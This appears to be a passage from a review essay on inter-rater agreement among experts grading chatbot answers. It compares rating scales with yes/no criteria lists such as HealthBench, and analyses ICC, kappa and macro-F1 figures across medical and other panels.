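A typical early example comes from Goodman, Patrinely and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy and Reliability of Chatbot Responses to Physician Questions*. Thirty-three physicians from 17 specialties supplied questions, and physicians scored ChatGPT's answers. One hard question, which appears in the preprint, *Assessing the Accuracy and Reliability of AI-Generated Medical Responses* (2023), asked whether a patient could start one type of heart drug immediately after stopping another. Two physicians who rated answers about lupus for *Evaluating ChatGPT's Utility in Biologic Therapy for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus* (2025) used the same pair of scales, with these definitions:

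| Mark | Accuracy | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Completely incorrect | Incomplete: covers some aspects but omits important information |
| 2 | More incorrect than correct | Adequate: covers every aspect with enough information |
| 3 | About equally correct and incorrect | Comprehensive: covers every aspect and adds more than expected |
| 4 | More correct than incorrect | – |
| 5 | Nearly all correct | – |
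| 6 | Completely correct | – |

On the completeness scale, an answer that leaves nothing out gets a 2, and only one that adds something extra gets the top mark of 3. Two graders who agree that an answer is complete will therefore mark it differently if one likes background information and the other considers it padding. The scale mixes omission with length, which many people would call a matter of style.

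In a first set of 180 answers, the median accuracy mark was 5 and the average was 4.4. Physicians rated 71 answers completely correct and 15 completely incorrect. For completeness, they gave 96 answers a 3, 47 a 2 and 22 a 1, which adds up to only 165 answers. The missing 15 equals the number of completely incorrect answers, so the physicians probably didn't rate those for completeness.

The correlation between the two marks was only 0.4. This suggests that the physicians were judging two different things, although careless marking would also weaken the correlation. The correlation does not show whether a second physician would have given the same marks.

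### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

The most detailed evidence on that question comes from Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*. They wrote 90 messages that people might send a chatbot about their mental health, on subjects from suicidal thoughts to attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The messages varied in how serious the problem was and how openly the person described it. For example, someone with a drinking problem might admit to it or only hint at a change in their evening routine. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered all 90.

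Three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States, rated every answer on eight five-point scales, with a written description for each point. They did not know which system had written each answer. Before starting, they spent 90 minutes reviewing the scales together, rating practice answers and discussing their differences.

| Scale | ICC, one psychiatrist | ICC, average of three | Mean mark, A | Mean mark, B | Mean mark, C |
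|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 0.435 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Practical next steps and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
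| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |
| All scales pooled | 0.269 | 0.525 | 4.19 | 3.76 | 3.64 |

A common rule of thumb treats an ICC below 0.40 as poor, and every scale falls well below that for a single psychiatrist.

These figures make the disagreement seem larger than it was. Jafari and colleagues also calculated how far the three marks lay, on average, from their mean. The overall average was about 0.52, slightly more than the 0.44 that results when two psychiatrists give an answer a 4 and the third gives it a 3. The ICC is probably low in part because the answers were similar in quality.

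Agreement was worst on boundaries and disclaimers, the scale for how clearly an answer stated the AI's limits and advised professional help. Psychiatrist C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2, while A's marks ranged over 3, 4 and 5. Adding 1.69 to all of C's marks, the usual correction for what looks like severity, would raise C's average to A's. The two would still disagree on individual answers, because nearly all of C's adjusted marks would be 3.69, whatever A had thought of the answer.

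Krippendorff's alpha on this scale was −0.20. Jafari and colleagues take the negative value to mean that when one psychiatrist marked high, the others marked low. But the ICC for the same marks is slightly positive, which would not be possible if the psychiatrists had generally ranked the answers in opposite orders. A likelier cause is the large gap between C's average mark and those of the other two psychiatrists.

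On the published harm scales, a 5 means no foreseeable harm, but the researchers' discussion treats a high mark as meaning more harm. They conclude that C considered the answers both more dangerous and less helpful than A and B did. If the psychiatrists followed the published descriptions, however, C judged the answers safer than A or B did, and objected mainly to their lack of warmth and disclaimers.

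The eight scales also produced fewer than eight separate judgements. The correlation was 0.91 between marks for severity and likelihood of harm, and 0.90 between B's marks for empathy and for boundaries, although a chatbot can easily be warm without mentioning that it is an AI. B may have formed one general impression of each answer and used it for both scales.

Graders disagreed most on some of the most dangerous subjects. The average distance from the mean was 0.602 for answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations, 0.598 for suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.564 for delusions. The other six subjects ranged from 0.461 (ADHD) to 0.495 (hopelessness). The six most disputed answers all concerned suicide or self-harm. The gap between suicide and ADHD is unlikely to be due to chance (the 95% interval runs from 0.024 to 0.256), but it is modest, since the ADHD answers still drew about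 three-quarters as much disagreement. Even so, a single psychiatrist's marks are a poor basis for claiming that a chatbot handles suicidal users safely.

### How the psychiatrists explained their marks

After the marking, the researchers interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes. Psychiatrist A first asked whether an answer could hurt someone, and generally rated answers that avoided harm well, even if they missed a chance to help. B cared most about whether the person would seek help, and thought a safe but cold answer could fail by driving them away. C emphasised the user's culture and circumstances, which a chatbot usually can't know.

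This affected how they treated omissions. A did not penalise missed opportunities for deeper engagement. C said the harm in an answer was often a missed opportunity to direct someone towards help, and found it hard to say how damaging that was. A grader who thinks like C can lower an answer's safety mark for an omission.

In the interviews, A and C also explained their marks for boundaries. C gave a high mark only if the answer explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, and was surprised by how few did. A was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

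Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists held coherent but incompatible views of good care. They doubt that more training or discussion would help, because the psychiatrists could agree only if some of them gave up a defensible position. They also object to averaging the marks, since the result may be a mark that no psychiatrist would defend.

That argument is persuasive about what a chatbot should disclose, but it explains the marks less well because the boundaries scale has a gap. A 2 is for an answer that has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment. A 4 requires a clear statement of the AI's role and, when needed, a recommendation to seek professional care. An answer that recommends seeing a doctor, diagnoses nothing and never mentions AI fits neither description. Rater A apparently rounded such answers up and rater C rounded them down, much as the Thai examiners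 did when their mark scheme didn't specify how many marks to deduct for a missing section number. Two yes/no questions, one about whether the answer stated the AI's role and one about whether it recommended professional care, would probably have produced close agreement on what each answer contained. The psychiatrists could then have argued openly about how much each item mattered.

Other disagreements would remain even if the scale were worded more precisely. B pointed out that graders have to imagine the patient reading the answer, and two graders may imagine different patients. The interviews are weaker evidence than the marks, since they record how three people explained their decisions afterwards.

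### Other panels

Like these psychiatrists, counselling experts in a Japanese study showed low agreement. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*, Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts rate 18 simulated sessions in which AI systems played both counsellor and client. The scales came from motivational interviewing, a method in which the counsellor draws out the client's own reasons for change. On four of the five scales, the ICC for a single expert was between 0.20 and 0.26. On the fifth, which measured how well the counsellor responded to a client's arguments against changing, it was 0.03.

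Panels in physical medicine can agree as poorly. In *GPT-based chatbot tools are still unreliable* (Bortoli, Fiore and colleagues, 2024), three orthopaedic surgeons and two infectious disease specialists rated 90 chatbot answers about infected hip and knee replacements. The ICC for the total mark was 0.19. In *The utility of generative artificial intelligence Chatbot (ChatGPT)* (Jin, Abola and colleagues, 2025), two experienced anaesthesiologists rated ChatGPT's teaching material on three-point scales. Their weighted kappa on long answers was −0.14 for accuracy and 0.16 for completeness.

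Other panels agreed much better. *Human medical documentation significantly outperforms ChatGPT‐4o in critical clinical dimensions* (Camathias, Papp and colleagues, 2026) compared a surgeon's and ChatGPT's summaries of consultations with 20 young people who had knee problems. The ICC for the overall impressions of three orthopaedic specialists was 0.64. In *Comparative evaluation of large language models for esophageal cancer patient education* (Hang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a doctor and a senior nurse rated 90 chatbot answers to patients' questions about oesophageal cancer, and the ICC exceeded 0.83 on every instrument. In *The assessment of ChatGPT‐4's performance compared to expert's consensus* (Yokoe, Roversi and colleagues, 2025), two surgeons judged 17 answers about unstable ankles and never disagreed about accuracy.

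| Panel | Graders | Items rated | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health (Jafari and colleagues) | 3 | 360 | ICC 0.09–0.30 (one grader) |
| Counselling (Kiuchi and colleagues) | 15, with 8–10 per session | 18 | ICC 0.03–0.26 (one grader) |
| Joint infection (Bortoli and colleagues) | 5 | 90 | ICC 0.03–0.19 (version not stated) |
| Anaesthesiology, long answers (Jin and colleagues) | 2 | 30, plus 5 lecture outlines | Weighted kappa −0.14 and 0.16 |
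| Knee consultations (Camathias and colleagues) | 3 | 40 | ICC 0.42–0.71 (version not stated) |
| Oesophageal cancer (Hang and colleagues) | 2 | 90 | ICC 0.83–0.86 (one grader) |
| Ankle instability (Yokoe and colleagues) | 2 | 17 | Kappa 0.75–1.00 |

### Why the panels differ so much

Part of the spread could come from the choice of statistic. Kiuchi and colleagues report ICCs of 0.20 to 0.26 for a single expert's marks and 0.79 to 0.84 for averaged marks on the same four scales. The averaged figures are also too high for the panels used, because they match what an average of 15 experts would give, and each session had only 8 to 10. For nine experts, the same calculation gives about 0.69 to 0.76. Kiuchi and colleagues warn that the averaged figures do not directly describe the session averages used in their study.

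Averaging might explain the knee result, but it can't explain the oesophageal result, which is for a single grader. If 0.64 describes the average of three specialists, the figure for one would be about 0.37, not far above the figure for the psychiatrists' best scale.

The range of quality among the answers also affects kappa. Both graders gave the top accuracy mark to at least 22 of the 30 long anaesthesiology answers, so they agreed on most of them, but their kappa was still below zero. The same two graders reached 0.45 on 60 other answers, where the marks varied more because the set included replies to misleading questions and requests for references, which ChatGPT had handled badly.

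*When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025), a larger comparison, supports the same conclusion. Three experts with psychiatric training and four AI graders rated nine AI systems' answers in 1,000 conversations. The experts' average marks for the nine systems ranged from 3.07 to 4.51 on guidance, but only from 4.46 to 4.96 on safety. The AI graders' consistency with the experts, measured on those averages, was 0.85 to 0.95 for guidance and 0.26 to 0.69 for safety. When every system scores close to the maximum, small differences of opinion are enough to change their ranking.

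Experts sometimes have almost nothing to rate. The Japanese experts found the simulated clients compliant and formal, with little resistance to change, so they had few chances to see how the counsellor handled resistance. Their agreement on that scale fell to 0.03. Something similar may have happened with the knee summaries. Agreement was lowest (0.42) on whether a summary recorded previous treatment completely, and some of these young patients may have had no treatment to record. The marks on that criterion were also the most spread out, but widely scattered marks do not prove that the answers themselves differed.

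Graders with different levels of experience agree when the differences between answers are large. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (2025), a beginner, an advanced evaluator and an expert compared physicians' and a chatbot's answers to 70 questions about medicines. Each preferred the physician's answer at least 97% of the time, and their agreement (alpha) was 0.94. That figure depends on how the researchers labelled the verdicts. It is consistent with labels that were used about equally often, such as "first answer" and "second answer". With the labels "physician" and "chatbot", the same verdicts would give an alpha of about zero, because almost every verdict was "physician". The evaluators agreed much less (0.49) on which answers contained a factual error. The advanced evaluator found errors in 33% of the chatbot's answers, and the expert found them in 56%.

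But the range of quality does not explain every result. On a five-point scale of overall quality, at least half of the oesophageal answers had an average mark of exactly 4, yet the ICC was 0.86. The three chatbots did differ consistently on a 30-point instrument, with median totals of 20, 22 and 25.5, so much of the agreement there may have come from graders ranking the chatbots in the same order.

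A better-supported explanation is that the successful panels had something external to check against. The knee specialists listened to a recording of each consultation before rating its summary, and they agreed best (0.71) on whether the summary put events in the right order. The oesophageal pair used clinical guidelines, and one of their instruments consists of five yes/no questions, such as whether the answer lists further sources of information. The ankle surgeons compared each answer with a published expert consensus. The psychiatrists, by contrast, had detailed scales but no reference answer. The explanation remains tentative because no study varied this factor alone, and the oesophageal pair agreed just as well when using instruments based on a more general impression.

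Experts can disagree even when they use established scales. The Japanese scales came from a well-known coding manual, but the experts had not trained together in applying them. Kiuchi and colleagues note that formal training in the manual took 39 to 40 hours in earlier studies, and that even then agreement on some scales was only fair.

The evidence on shorter preparation is mixed. The oesophageal pair trained on the instruments and practised on ten answers before the real marking. The psychiatrists also trained and practised together, and the anaesthesiologists each received a scoring guide and some test answers, but agreement was poor within both panels. A short session may mainly help people who already mark in much the same way, though the psychiatrists might have agreed even less without theirs.

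Small numbers can make agreement look more secure than it is. In the ankle study, kappa for incompleteness was 0.77. The published marks show that one surgeon called three answers incomplete and the other called two of those three incomplete, so they disagreed on only one answer. If the second surgeon had called only one of the three incomplete, kappa would have been 0.45.

A more serious problem is that those marks don't follow the study's own definition, which tells graders to consider incompleteness only if an answer is accurate. Both surgeons had judged inaccurate all three of the answers that either called incomplete. Neither found any omission in the 11 accurate answers, so the 0.77 doesn't measure whether surgeons agree on what is missing from a correct answer.

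The remaining argument is that experts disagree because their field does. The ankle study shows how a panel can avoid this problem. In the survey that Yokoe and colleagues used as their source, 12 of 30 surgeons said they request stress X-rays before operating and 18 said they do not. The two graders only had to decide whether ChatGPT's answer matched the majority, so their grades did not reflect this division. Their perfect agreement shows that they could interpret the consensus in the same way, but not that surgeons agree about ankle care.

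Within single studies, the evidence for this explanation is weaker than one might expect. Bortoli and colleagues describe the treatment of joint infections as less standardised than their diagnosis, but agreement was about equally poor on both (0.18 and 0.20). In the mental-health study, the ICC was 0.204 for both correctness and empathy, although competing philosophies of care should affect judgements of fact less than judgements of warmth. The more experienced members of the joint infection panel also agreed less with each other than the other members did (ICCs of 0.09 and 0.25), though the panel had only five people in total.

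### Whether completeness is harder to score than accuracy

Experts might agree less about completeness than about accuracy, because a grader has to think of what the answer should have contained, and two specialists may expect different things. Few panels report agreement on both scales.

| Panel | Accuracy | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Ankle instability (kappa) | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Joint infection, all answers (ICC) | 0.17 | 0.03 |
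| Joint infection, diagnosis only | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Joint infection, treatment only | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Knee consultations (ICC) | 0.71 (order of events) | 0.42 (previous treatment) |
| Anaesthesiology, long answers (weighted kappa) | −0.14 | 0.16 |

Three of the four panels agreed less on completeness than on accuracy, but the evidence from each is weak. The ankle figure comes from one disagreement about an answer that was wrong anyway. The knee figures compare two narrow criteria, and the lower one may reflect patients with no previous treatment. In the joint infection study, the difference disappears for questions about diagnosis. That study's accuracy figure for all answers is also higher than the figure for either half, which is unusual and suggests these estimates are unstable.

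In the mental-health study, the scale closest to completeness was relevance, which covered whether an answer addressed every part of the user's message. The psychiatrists agreed slightly more on relevance (0.256) than on correctness (0.204), but the confidence intervals overlap heavily.

The anaesthesiology panel's results directly contradict the expected pattern, and its two graders offered a possible reason. ChatGPT often included more information than the question called for, and some of the extra information was wrong. The graders were unsure how to treat mistakes in unrequested material. One grader might deduct a mark for such a mistake while another ignores it because the answer to the question itself is correct. So padding, which looks like a fault of style, can cause disagreement about accuracy.

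## Yes/no judgements on separate criteria

When graders mark each criterion on a list as "met" or "not met", the person who wrote the list has already decided what a complete answer would contain, whereas on a rating scale each grader decides this.

Santos, Bonás and colleagues (2026), in *BLUEX v2*, give an example from their collection of open questions from the entrance examinations of two Brazilian universities. A question asks what ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy, does when a muscle contracts. The official answer is one sentence, which becomes three criteria. Suppose that a candidate describes ATP as an energy source and names the right proteins, but leaves out what the energy is for:

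| Criterion | Verdict |
|---|---|
| ATP supplies energy for the process | Met |
| The energy separates the links (cross-bridges) between the proteins | Not met |
| The proteins are actin and myosin | Met |

The answer scores two-thirds of the marks, or 6.67 out of 10. Nothing in it is wrong, so a grader who gave one overall mark could easily overlook the missing step. With the list, the grader has to look for that step, and the record shows where the answer lost marks.

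Careful wording can also keep style out of the judgement. In *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice*, Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues (2026) wrote items for grading video consultations by doctors and AI systems. They included an item only if omitting it from the consultation could plausibly change the patient's assessment or care, and they worded items so that different consulting styles could satisfy them. In a back-pain case, the required warning signs included fever, chills and injected drug use, and a doctor who covered them briefly still got credit.

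### How HealthBench scores an answer

OpenAI published HealthBench in 2025. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of such mark schemes, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for its 5,000 medical conversations. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, positive for content the answer should include and negative for content it should not. The score is the points earned divided by the total positive points available.

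Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a guide in a UK government library of AI tests, illustrates the rules with an invented conversation. A woman with diabetes is about to start insulin and is afraid of needles and of low blood sugar. These are the criteria for the reply:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Explains why patients need insulin | +5 |
| Gives instructions for safety monitoring | +7 |
| Addresses the fear of needles | +6 |
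| Recommends consulting a clinician about doses | +4 |
| Fabricates clinical information | −8 |
| Gives an overly complex technical explanation | −2 |

A reply that does everything right earns 22 of 22 points. If it left out the monitoring instructions, it would earn 15, for a score of 0.68. A reply that included everything but also invented a clinical fact would earn 14, or 0.64, and one whose only fault was excessive complexity would earn 20, or 0.91. The important omission therefore loses 7 points, almost as many as the 8 for the fabrication, while the style fault loses only 2. Whoever wrote the list decided how much each fault matters when assigning the points, so the grader doesn't have to weigh one kind of fault against another.

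Every HealthBench criterion also belongs to one of five categories, which OpenAI calls axes: completeness (39% of the criteria), accuracy (33%), awareness of the user's situation (16%), communication quality (8%) and following instructions (4%). Accuracy includes admitting uncertainty where the evidence is unclear, according to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025). Communication quality covers clarity, structure and a suitable level of technical language.

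Content and communication criteria sometimes overlap. In the insulin example, "addresses the fear of needles" is labelled as communication, but a reply that fails it has also left out a subject the patient raised.

Lists of criteria record omissions better than errors, because no author can foresee everything that might be wrong with an answer. A false statement that no criterion covers does not lower the score. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used 41,180 HealthBench criteria to grade Google's AI-written search summaries. About 70% of the criteria described content to include and 30% described content to avoid. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) tested whether criteria could distinguish original answers from versions containing false statements. Adding HealthBench criteria helped at first, but the benefit levelled off because extra criteria are useful only if they address the particular falsehood.

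A criterion can also be marked "not met" because the answer omits something that practising doctors would leave out too. Physicians who wrote HealthBench answers without AI help scored only 0.13. In Zheng, Li and colleagues' *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese collection with 30 criteria for each case, physicians' own answers met an average of 10.2. Doctors may score low because they write briefly or treat much of what the lists require as optional.

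Occasionally the criteria themselves are at fault. *Position* (2026) compared the 1,135 criteria in HealthBench Professional, a later set built around clinicians' questions, with medical guidelines. An AI system made the comparisons, with manual checks. Of the 985 clinical criteria, guidelines supported 881 and contradicted 28. An answer could lose points on those 28 for following the guideline, even if the graders agreed with each other.

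### How often physicians agree about HealthBench criteria

An AI grader normally applies HealthBench's criteria. To check the grader, OpenAI had physicians grade a sample of answers against 34 "consensus" criteria, which apply to many conversations and cover matters such as when to refer someone to emergency care. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses the resulting 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians. The verdicts cover 29,511 cases, each consisting of one answer judged against one criterion, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of these cases.

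They were therefore unanimous on 77.5%, which is higher than the 55% to 75% agreement that OpenAI reported between physicians. The difference probably comes from the measure. Studies of this kind often use macro-F1, which for two graders is the average of their agreement on "met" and their agreement on "not met", each calculated with the formula given earlier for safe and unsafe answers. Two graders who guess, but use "met" as often as each other, score about 0.5. Macro-F1 between HealthBench physicians ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 across conversation themes, which nearly matches OpenAI's range.

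The published totals allow an estimate for the whole dataset. Physicians gave "met" as 77% of their verdicts. If every case had exactly two graders, the verdicts would divide like this:

| Both "met" | Split | Both "not met" |
|---|---|---|
| 65.75% | 22.5% | 11.75% |

Agreement is then about 85% on "met" but only 51% on "not met". Macro-F1 is 0.68 and kappa is about 0.36. When one physician marked a criterion "not met", a second physician would have agreed only about half the time. A list of criteria makes a possible omission visible, but a single physician's verdict is weak evidence that the omission is real. ("Not met" also covers failures other than missing content, so agreement about omissions alone could be higher or lower.)

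This is a disappointing result for criteria that OpenAI selected because physicians agreed they were important. The check did not cover the criteria written for individual conversations, which make up most of HealthBench, so the result may not apply to them.

### How much depends on the physician, the criterion and the case

Borgohain and Mariathas then divided the variation in the verdicts into parts. They counted "met" as 1 and "not met" as 0, and fitted a statistical model in which each verdict depends on the physician's general leniency, how easy the criterion is to satisfy, and a remainder.

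| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Remainder | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

Differences between physicians account for a tiny share of the variation, so harsh or lenient marking was not the main problem. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the rate of split cases by 0.06 percentage points. By contrast, one psychiatrist on the mental-health panel marked far below the others on an entire scale.

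The criterion explains a larger share of the variation in verdicts, but mostly because answers satisfy some criteria more often than others. It explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed with each other.

Borgohain and Mariathas interpret the remaining 81.8% as case-specific disagreement and random slips. That figure is too high for those two sources alone, because their model has no separate term for the answer. If one answer tells a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance and another doesn't, two physicians might agree perfectly about both, but the difference between the answers would still be counted in the 81.8%.

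The rate of disagreement can roughly separate the two. When two physicians split, their verdicts of 1 and 0 have a variance of 0.5. About 22% of pairs disagreed, so the average variance within a case is 0.5 × 0.22, or 0.11. Subtracting the variance due to differences in the physicians' general leniency leaves about 0.106 for case-specific disagreement and slips.

| Source | Approximate share |
|---|---|
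| Physicians' general leniency | 2% |
| How easy the criterion is to satisfy | 16% |
| Other differences between cases, on which physicians agree | 23% |
| Case-specific disagreement and slips | 59% |

Case-specific disagreement still accounts for by far the largest share of the variation, about 25 times as much as leniency, but that share is about three-fifths rather than four-fifths.

No physician judged the same case twice, so we can't tell from the data how much of that share is considered opinion and how much is inconsistency. Inconsistency could be a substantial part. Borgohain and Mariathas cite research in which pathologists re-examining borderline breast biopsies repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

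Most attempts to predict where physicians would split failed. No two of the 26 medical specialties differed reliably in how often their cases caused a split, and longer answers did not cause detectably more disagreement. Criteria that called for a value judgement caused slightly more disagreement than factual ones, but this wording and answer length together explained only 1.2% of the variation. Software that represented the meaning of each conversation, answer and criterion predicted splits no better than chance. Physicians seemed to agree no more often on cases in their own specialty, but this finding is weak because the researchers had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases OpenAI had assigned them.

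### Missing information and real medical uncertainty

Whether the right advice was uncertain, and why, did make a clear difference. Physicians had separately labelled some of the conversations for this. Uncertainty is reducible if more information would resolve it, for example if the user left out a relevant symptom or asked an ambiguous question. It is irreducible if medicine has no settled answer.

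| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians split | Odds of a split, compared with no uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | – |
| Irreducible only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 times (95% interval 0.82–1.25) |
| Some reducible | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 times (2.13–3.06) |

The odds are the chance of a split divided by the chance of no split, so a 13.2% chance gives odds of 0.15 and a 28.0% chance gives odds of 0.39. Multiplying the odds by 2.55 therefore roughly doubles the chance of a split here.

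Graders could disagree about how an answer should handle missing information. In an invented example, a parent asks how much of a painkiller to give a child but doesn't mention the child's weight. The chatbot explains that the dose depends on weight and tells the parent to check the packet. One physician could decide that this meets the criterion "seeks the information needed to answer safely" because it directs the parent to the missing fact, while another would require the chatbot to ask for the weight. When the evidence for a treatment is mixed, the criterion may only require the answer to say so, which is easier to check.

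The result is evidence against the idea that experts disagree about AI answers mainly because their field is unsettled, but it has limits. Physicians split 19.2% of the time across the three groups together, exactly the rate for HealthBench's theme of responding under uncertainty, so the finding probably comes from that theme alone. The comparison also does not adjust for the criterion, so if conversations with missing information came with different criteria, those could explain some of the extra disagreement. The interval for irreducible uncertainty is consistent with a modest effect, with the odds of a split up to 25% higher. The labels explain only 3.4% of the variation in whether physicians split, so supplying the missing information would leave most of the disagreement.

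A second set of labels is consistent with this finding. Physicians disagreed on 35.3% of cases where the conversation lacked enough context and on 25.8% of cases where it had enough.

Disagreement also seemed to depend on the quality of the answer. Physicians split on 1.9% of cases with an average pass rate above 94%, but on 38.5% of those with a pass rate below half. Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that physicians agree about clearly good and clearly bad answers and divide over borderline ones. Part of this pattern arises because they estimated quality from the same verdicts. Exactly two physicians judged 94.1% of the cases, and when two physicians split, half their verdicts are passes. When the researchers left a case's own verdicts out of its quality estimate, the share of variation that quality explained fell from 8.3% to 3.0%. A split between two physicians also doesn't show which one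 had the unusual view, because neither is in the majority.

### Agreement in other collections of criteria

Some graders who use yes/no criteria agree much more closely than the HealthBench physicians did. In the Brazilian study, two reviewers independently judged five AI systems' answers to 11 questions and gave the same verdict on 94.5% of 200 criteria (kappa = 0.82).

| Collection | Field | Graders | Macro-F1 | Kappa |
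|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (Borgohain and Mariathas) | Medicine | 186 physicians, usually 2 per case | About 0.68 | About 0.36 |
| ClinConsensus (Zheng and colleagues) | Medicine in China | Two groups, 135 physicians in all | 0.77 | About 0.54 |
| PRBench (Akyürek and colleagues) | Law and finance | 2 experts per task | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| BLUEX v2 (Santos and colleagues) | School subjects | 2 reviewers | About 0.91 | 0.82 |
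| ProfBench (Wang and colleagues) | Physics, chemistry, finance and consulting | Original grader and 2 others | – | 0.91 |

Figures marked "about" are estimates from published totals. The two groups of physicians in ClinConsensus agreed on roughly 77% of verdicts, as the HealthBench physicians did. Kappa is higher in ClinConsensus because its physicians used "met" and "not met" almost equally often.

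That explanation does not work for the Brazilian result. Its kappa and raw agreement imply that one of the two verdicts was given about four times in five, much as in HealthBench. If "not met" was the rarer verdict, the Brazilian reviewers agreed on it about 85% of the time, compared with 51% for the HealthBench physicians.

The Brazilian criteria were easier to apply because they came from short official answers. An AI system broke each answer into items that graders could check separately, such as whether the candidate names actin and myosin. But eleven questions are a small sample, and the reviewers were not necessarily qualified examiners. The result shows how consistently people can check specific facts in school subjects, which is easier than judging whether medical advice is adequate.

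*ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) shows that specialists can agree just as well on harder material. People with doctorates, business degrees or equivalent experience wrote its criteria for long professional reports. One finance criterion requires the report to state that breaching a particular fund's liquidity policy could hurt its credit rating. Reviewers marked 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement at some stage, and the authors revised them. Two further specialists then judged 1,127 combinations of answer and criterion again, with a kappa of 0.91 (Fleiss' version, which allows for more than two graders). Only 3% of the criteria concerned style, so the kappa almost entirely reflects agreement on content.

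Even when criteria are drafted under good rules, experts can agree on what an answer needs and still disagree about whether a particular answer contains it. For *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) collected 19,356 criteria from 182 legal and financial professionals. Each criterion had to cover exactly one point, contain everything needed to judge it, and be objective enough for most readers to reach the same verdict. Independent experts judged 93.9% of the criteria valid, but when two experts applied the criteria to AI answers on 101 tasks, kappa was only 0.59.

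Overlapping criteria cause a different problem, because an answer can lose marks twice for omitting one point. The rules of PRBench and *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) both prohibit repetition. For the second benchmark, a team of 14 clinicians wrote, checked and adjudicated criteria. They merged or separated criteria where one implied another, and distinguished wording such as "suggestive of" from "diagnostic of" according to the strength of the evidence.

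### Content that an answer only implies

Graders find a yes/no verdict hardest when an answer hints at a required point without stating it. Zheng and colleagues found that many of the ClinConsensus cases with the poorest agreement involved plausible answers that left something implicit, such as when to seek emergency help, who should avoid a medicine, or how to follow up. The Thai examiners had the same difficulty with item C1, in which the candidate described a legal rule without citing it.

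Agreement also varied with the AI system that had written the answers, from a macro-F1 of 0.71 for Kimi K2.5 to 0.84 for DeepSeek V3.2. But the four systems with the best agreement each had at least 21 graders in the second group of physicians, while the other seven had between 4 and 12. The differences in agreement could therefore come from who did the marking rather than from how much each system left unsaid.

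One way to handle implied content is to allow a middle verdict. Shah and colleagues scored each item 0 (absent), 1 (partly complete) or 2 (fully adequate). In *ResearchRubrics*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared two-way and three-way verdicts on long AI-written research reports, measuring agreement between nine human annotators and three AI graders. Agreement (macro-F1) was 0.72 to 0.76 when graders chose between "satisfied" and "not satisfied", and 0.53 to 0.57 when they could also choose "partially satisfied". Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without making the scores more informative.

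Most of that drop would occur even if the middle verdict were no harder to judge than the others. Guessing gives a macro-F1 of about 0.50 with two verdicts but 0.33 with three, so the graders scored about 0.2 above chance in both versions. The comparison also uses AI graders throughout, so it doesn't show whether two human experts would agree less if they could give partial credit.

### Accuracy, completeness and communication compared

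HealthBench's axes should allow a test of whether physicians agree less about completeness than about accuracy, but no published analysis reports how often verdicts split on each axis. Borgohain and Mariathas report rates by theme, from 19.2% for responding under uncertainty to 30.0% for seeking missing context. Adding axis labels to their model barely changed the unexplained variation. This suggests that the axis is not a major cause of disagreement, although two axes could still differ.

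Evidence from finance suggests that experts agree more easily on factual correctness than on how well the work is constructed. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), experts graded financial models, the spreadsheets that analysts use for forecasts and valuations. The graders' scores had a correlation of 0.986, though a correlation would not show whether one grader was consistently harsher than another. They disagreed about whether someone else could check, maintain and rely on the spreadsheet, and rarely about whether the numbers were right. For a financial analyst, these qualities are part of the spreadsheet's substance, even if they look like presentation.

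*Autorubric* (2026) reports agreement on separate criteria for general chatbot conversations. It compares labels assigned when the conversations were written with a second round of labelling on 50 of them, so it does not test expert graders.

| Criterion | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Naturalness | 0.87 |
| Satisfaction | 0.78 |
| Factual accuracy | 0.62 |
| Specificity | 0.57 |
| Response length | 0.51 |

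Naturalness and length are both style criteria, but they are at opposite ends of the table, so style as a whole was neither easier nor harder to judge than content. The figures for scales with several levels use weighted kappa, which makes small differences hard to interpret. When the two sets of labels differed on factual accuracy, it was typically over whether an omission counted as a factual gap. An accuracy criterion can therefore produce disagreement about completeness unless it specifies how to treat missing information.

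## How experts find omissions and weigh them against errors

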